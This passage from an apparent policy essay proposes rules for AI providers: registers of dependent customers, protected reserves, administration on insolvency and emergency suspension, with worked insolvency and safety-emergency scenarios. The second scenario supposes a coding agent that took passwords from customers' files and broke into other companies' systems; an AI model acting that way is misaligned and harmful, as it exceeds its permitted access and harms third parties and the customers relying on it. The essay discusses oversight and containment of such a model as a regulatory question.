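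A hospital that changes models would have to test the new one before trusting it with patients, because two models with the same average score may make different mistakes. A graphic designer could change provider in an afternoon and does not need the same protection. The law should therefore guarantee time to switch for customers who could suffer serious harm, without promising anyone a particular model forever.

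This difference allows an AI regulator to shut down a provider's entire service, which water law tries hard to prevent. Anglian Water had to keep 25 kilometres of pipe out of use, but no regulator would shut down the whole company, since its customers could not live without water. An AI regulator may have to order a full shutdown, and perhaps keep a model off the market permanently. It needs one set of duties for a company that has run out of money and another for a model that has become dangerous, with a clear rule for when both happen at once.

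A drafter could write them as follows.

1. Each large provider keeps a register of customers who could suffer serious harm if the service stopped suddenly. Each of these customers has a fallback and tests it once a year.
2. The provider keeps enough money, beyond the reach of its lenders, to serve registered customers for 180 days and to protect the weights for a year.
3. If the provider's available cash falls below three months of planned spending, the regulator must ask the court for an administrator within 14 days or publish its reasons for waiting.
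4. The administrator serves registered customers until they have moved, for up to 180 days, and gives everyone else at least 30 days to leave with their data. The administrator may not train new models.
5. If there is a serious and credible risk of grave harm, the regulator's emergency official can suspend all or part of a service immediately, even if the provider has broken no rule. If the board confirms the suspension within seven days, it can last for up to three months, after which the regulator needs a final order.
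6. A suspension overrides every duty to keep the service running and applies to administrators and compute providers as well. The official must still choose the least harmful of equally effective measures.
7. The provider's duties end only when registered customers have moved and the weights have gone to an approved successor or been destroyed.

The third rule responds to the experience of Thames Water. It requires a public explanation but does not force the regulator to act, because a company may be days away from a good rescue. The last rule replaces section 7, so a company could leave the market without a successor if its exit put nobody in danger.

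#### An insolvency

Suppose a provider spends $20 million a day and its cash falls to $1.7 billion. That is less than three months of spending, about $1.8 billion, so the regulator has 14 days to act. The provider says that new investors are interested, and the regulator publishes this as its reason for waiting. Three weeks later the investors withdraw, and the court appoints an administrator while the provider still has $1.3 billion in the bank.

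The administrator stops all training, which reduces spending to $8 million a day. The provider still earns $9 million a day at first, so ordinary customers can stay while the administrator looks for a buyer. If revenue then drops below $8 million a day, the administrator gives ordinary customers 30 days' notice. The protected reserve contains $90 million for serving the 300 registered customers, which costs $500,000 a day, so their service can continue for 180 days.

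By day 120, 280 of them have moved to other providers. The other 20 are hospitals whose fallback models made too many errors in testing, so they spend the remaining 60 days hiring pharmacists and returning to manual checks. No approved company wants to buy the weights, so the administrator destroys them while an inspector watches. The rule denies creditors the money an unapproved buyer might have paid, which would probably make loans to AI developers more expensive.

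The plan would work less well during a shortage of computing power, when other providers might have no room for 300 demanding customers. The yearly test should therefore include proof that the fallback provider has reserved enough capacity.

#### A safety emergency

Now suppose that a financially healthy provider reports on a Friday evening that its coding agent has found passwords in five customers' files and used them to enter other companies' systems. Nobody knows why the agent did this, and it is working for 200,000 customers. The provider has not broken any condition, because nobody had foreseen the problem.

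The emergency official suspends the agent at 8 p.m. but leaves the provider's chatbot running, since the chatbot cannot operate other software. The compute providers block the agent in case the developer's controls fail. An electricity company on the register uses the agent to maintain its systems. The company switches to its fallback, an older model that only suggests commands for an engineer to approve. Other customers have to wait or find another provider.

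The board hears from the provider on Tuesday. If the provider shows that the five customers had asked for those systems to be tested, the board can lift the suspension after four days. If the provider still has no explanation, the board confirms the suspension, and the provider must show that a repair works before the agent returns. The agent may still be running outside England, so the regulator should share the evidence with other governments on the first night.

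A mistaken suspension could cost the provider hundreds of millions of dollars. Compensating the provider would be fair, but a regulator with a budget of £100 million could not afford many such payments and might hesitate when it needed to act. It would be better for the regulator to pay nothing for an honest mistake and give the provider a hearing within days. The provider could still claim compensation if an official had acted in bad faith.

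If the suspension lasted for months, it might make the provider insolvent. The court would then appoint an administrator, whose job would normally be to keep the service going. But the suspension would still apply, and the administrator would have to move registered customers to their fallbacks without switching the agent back on.
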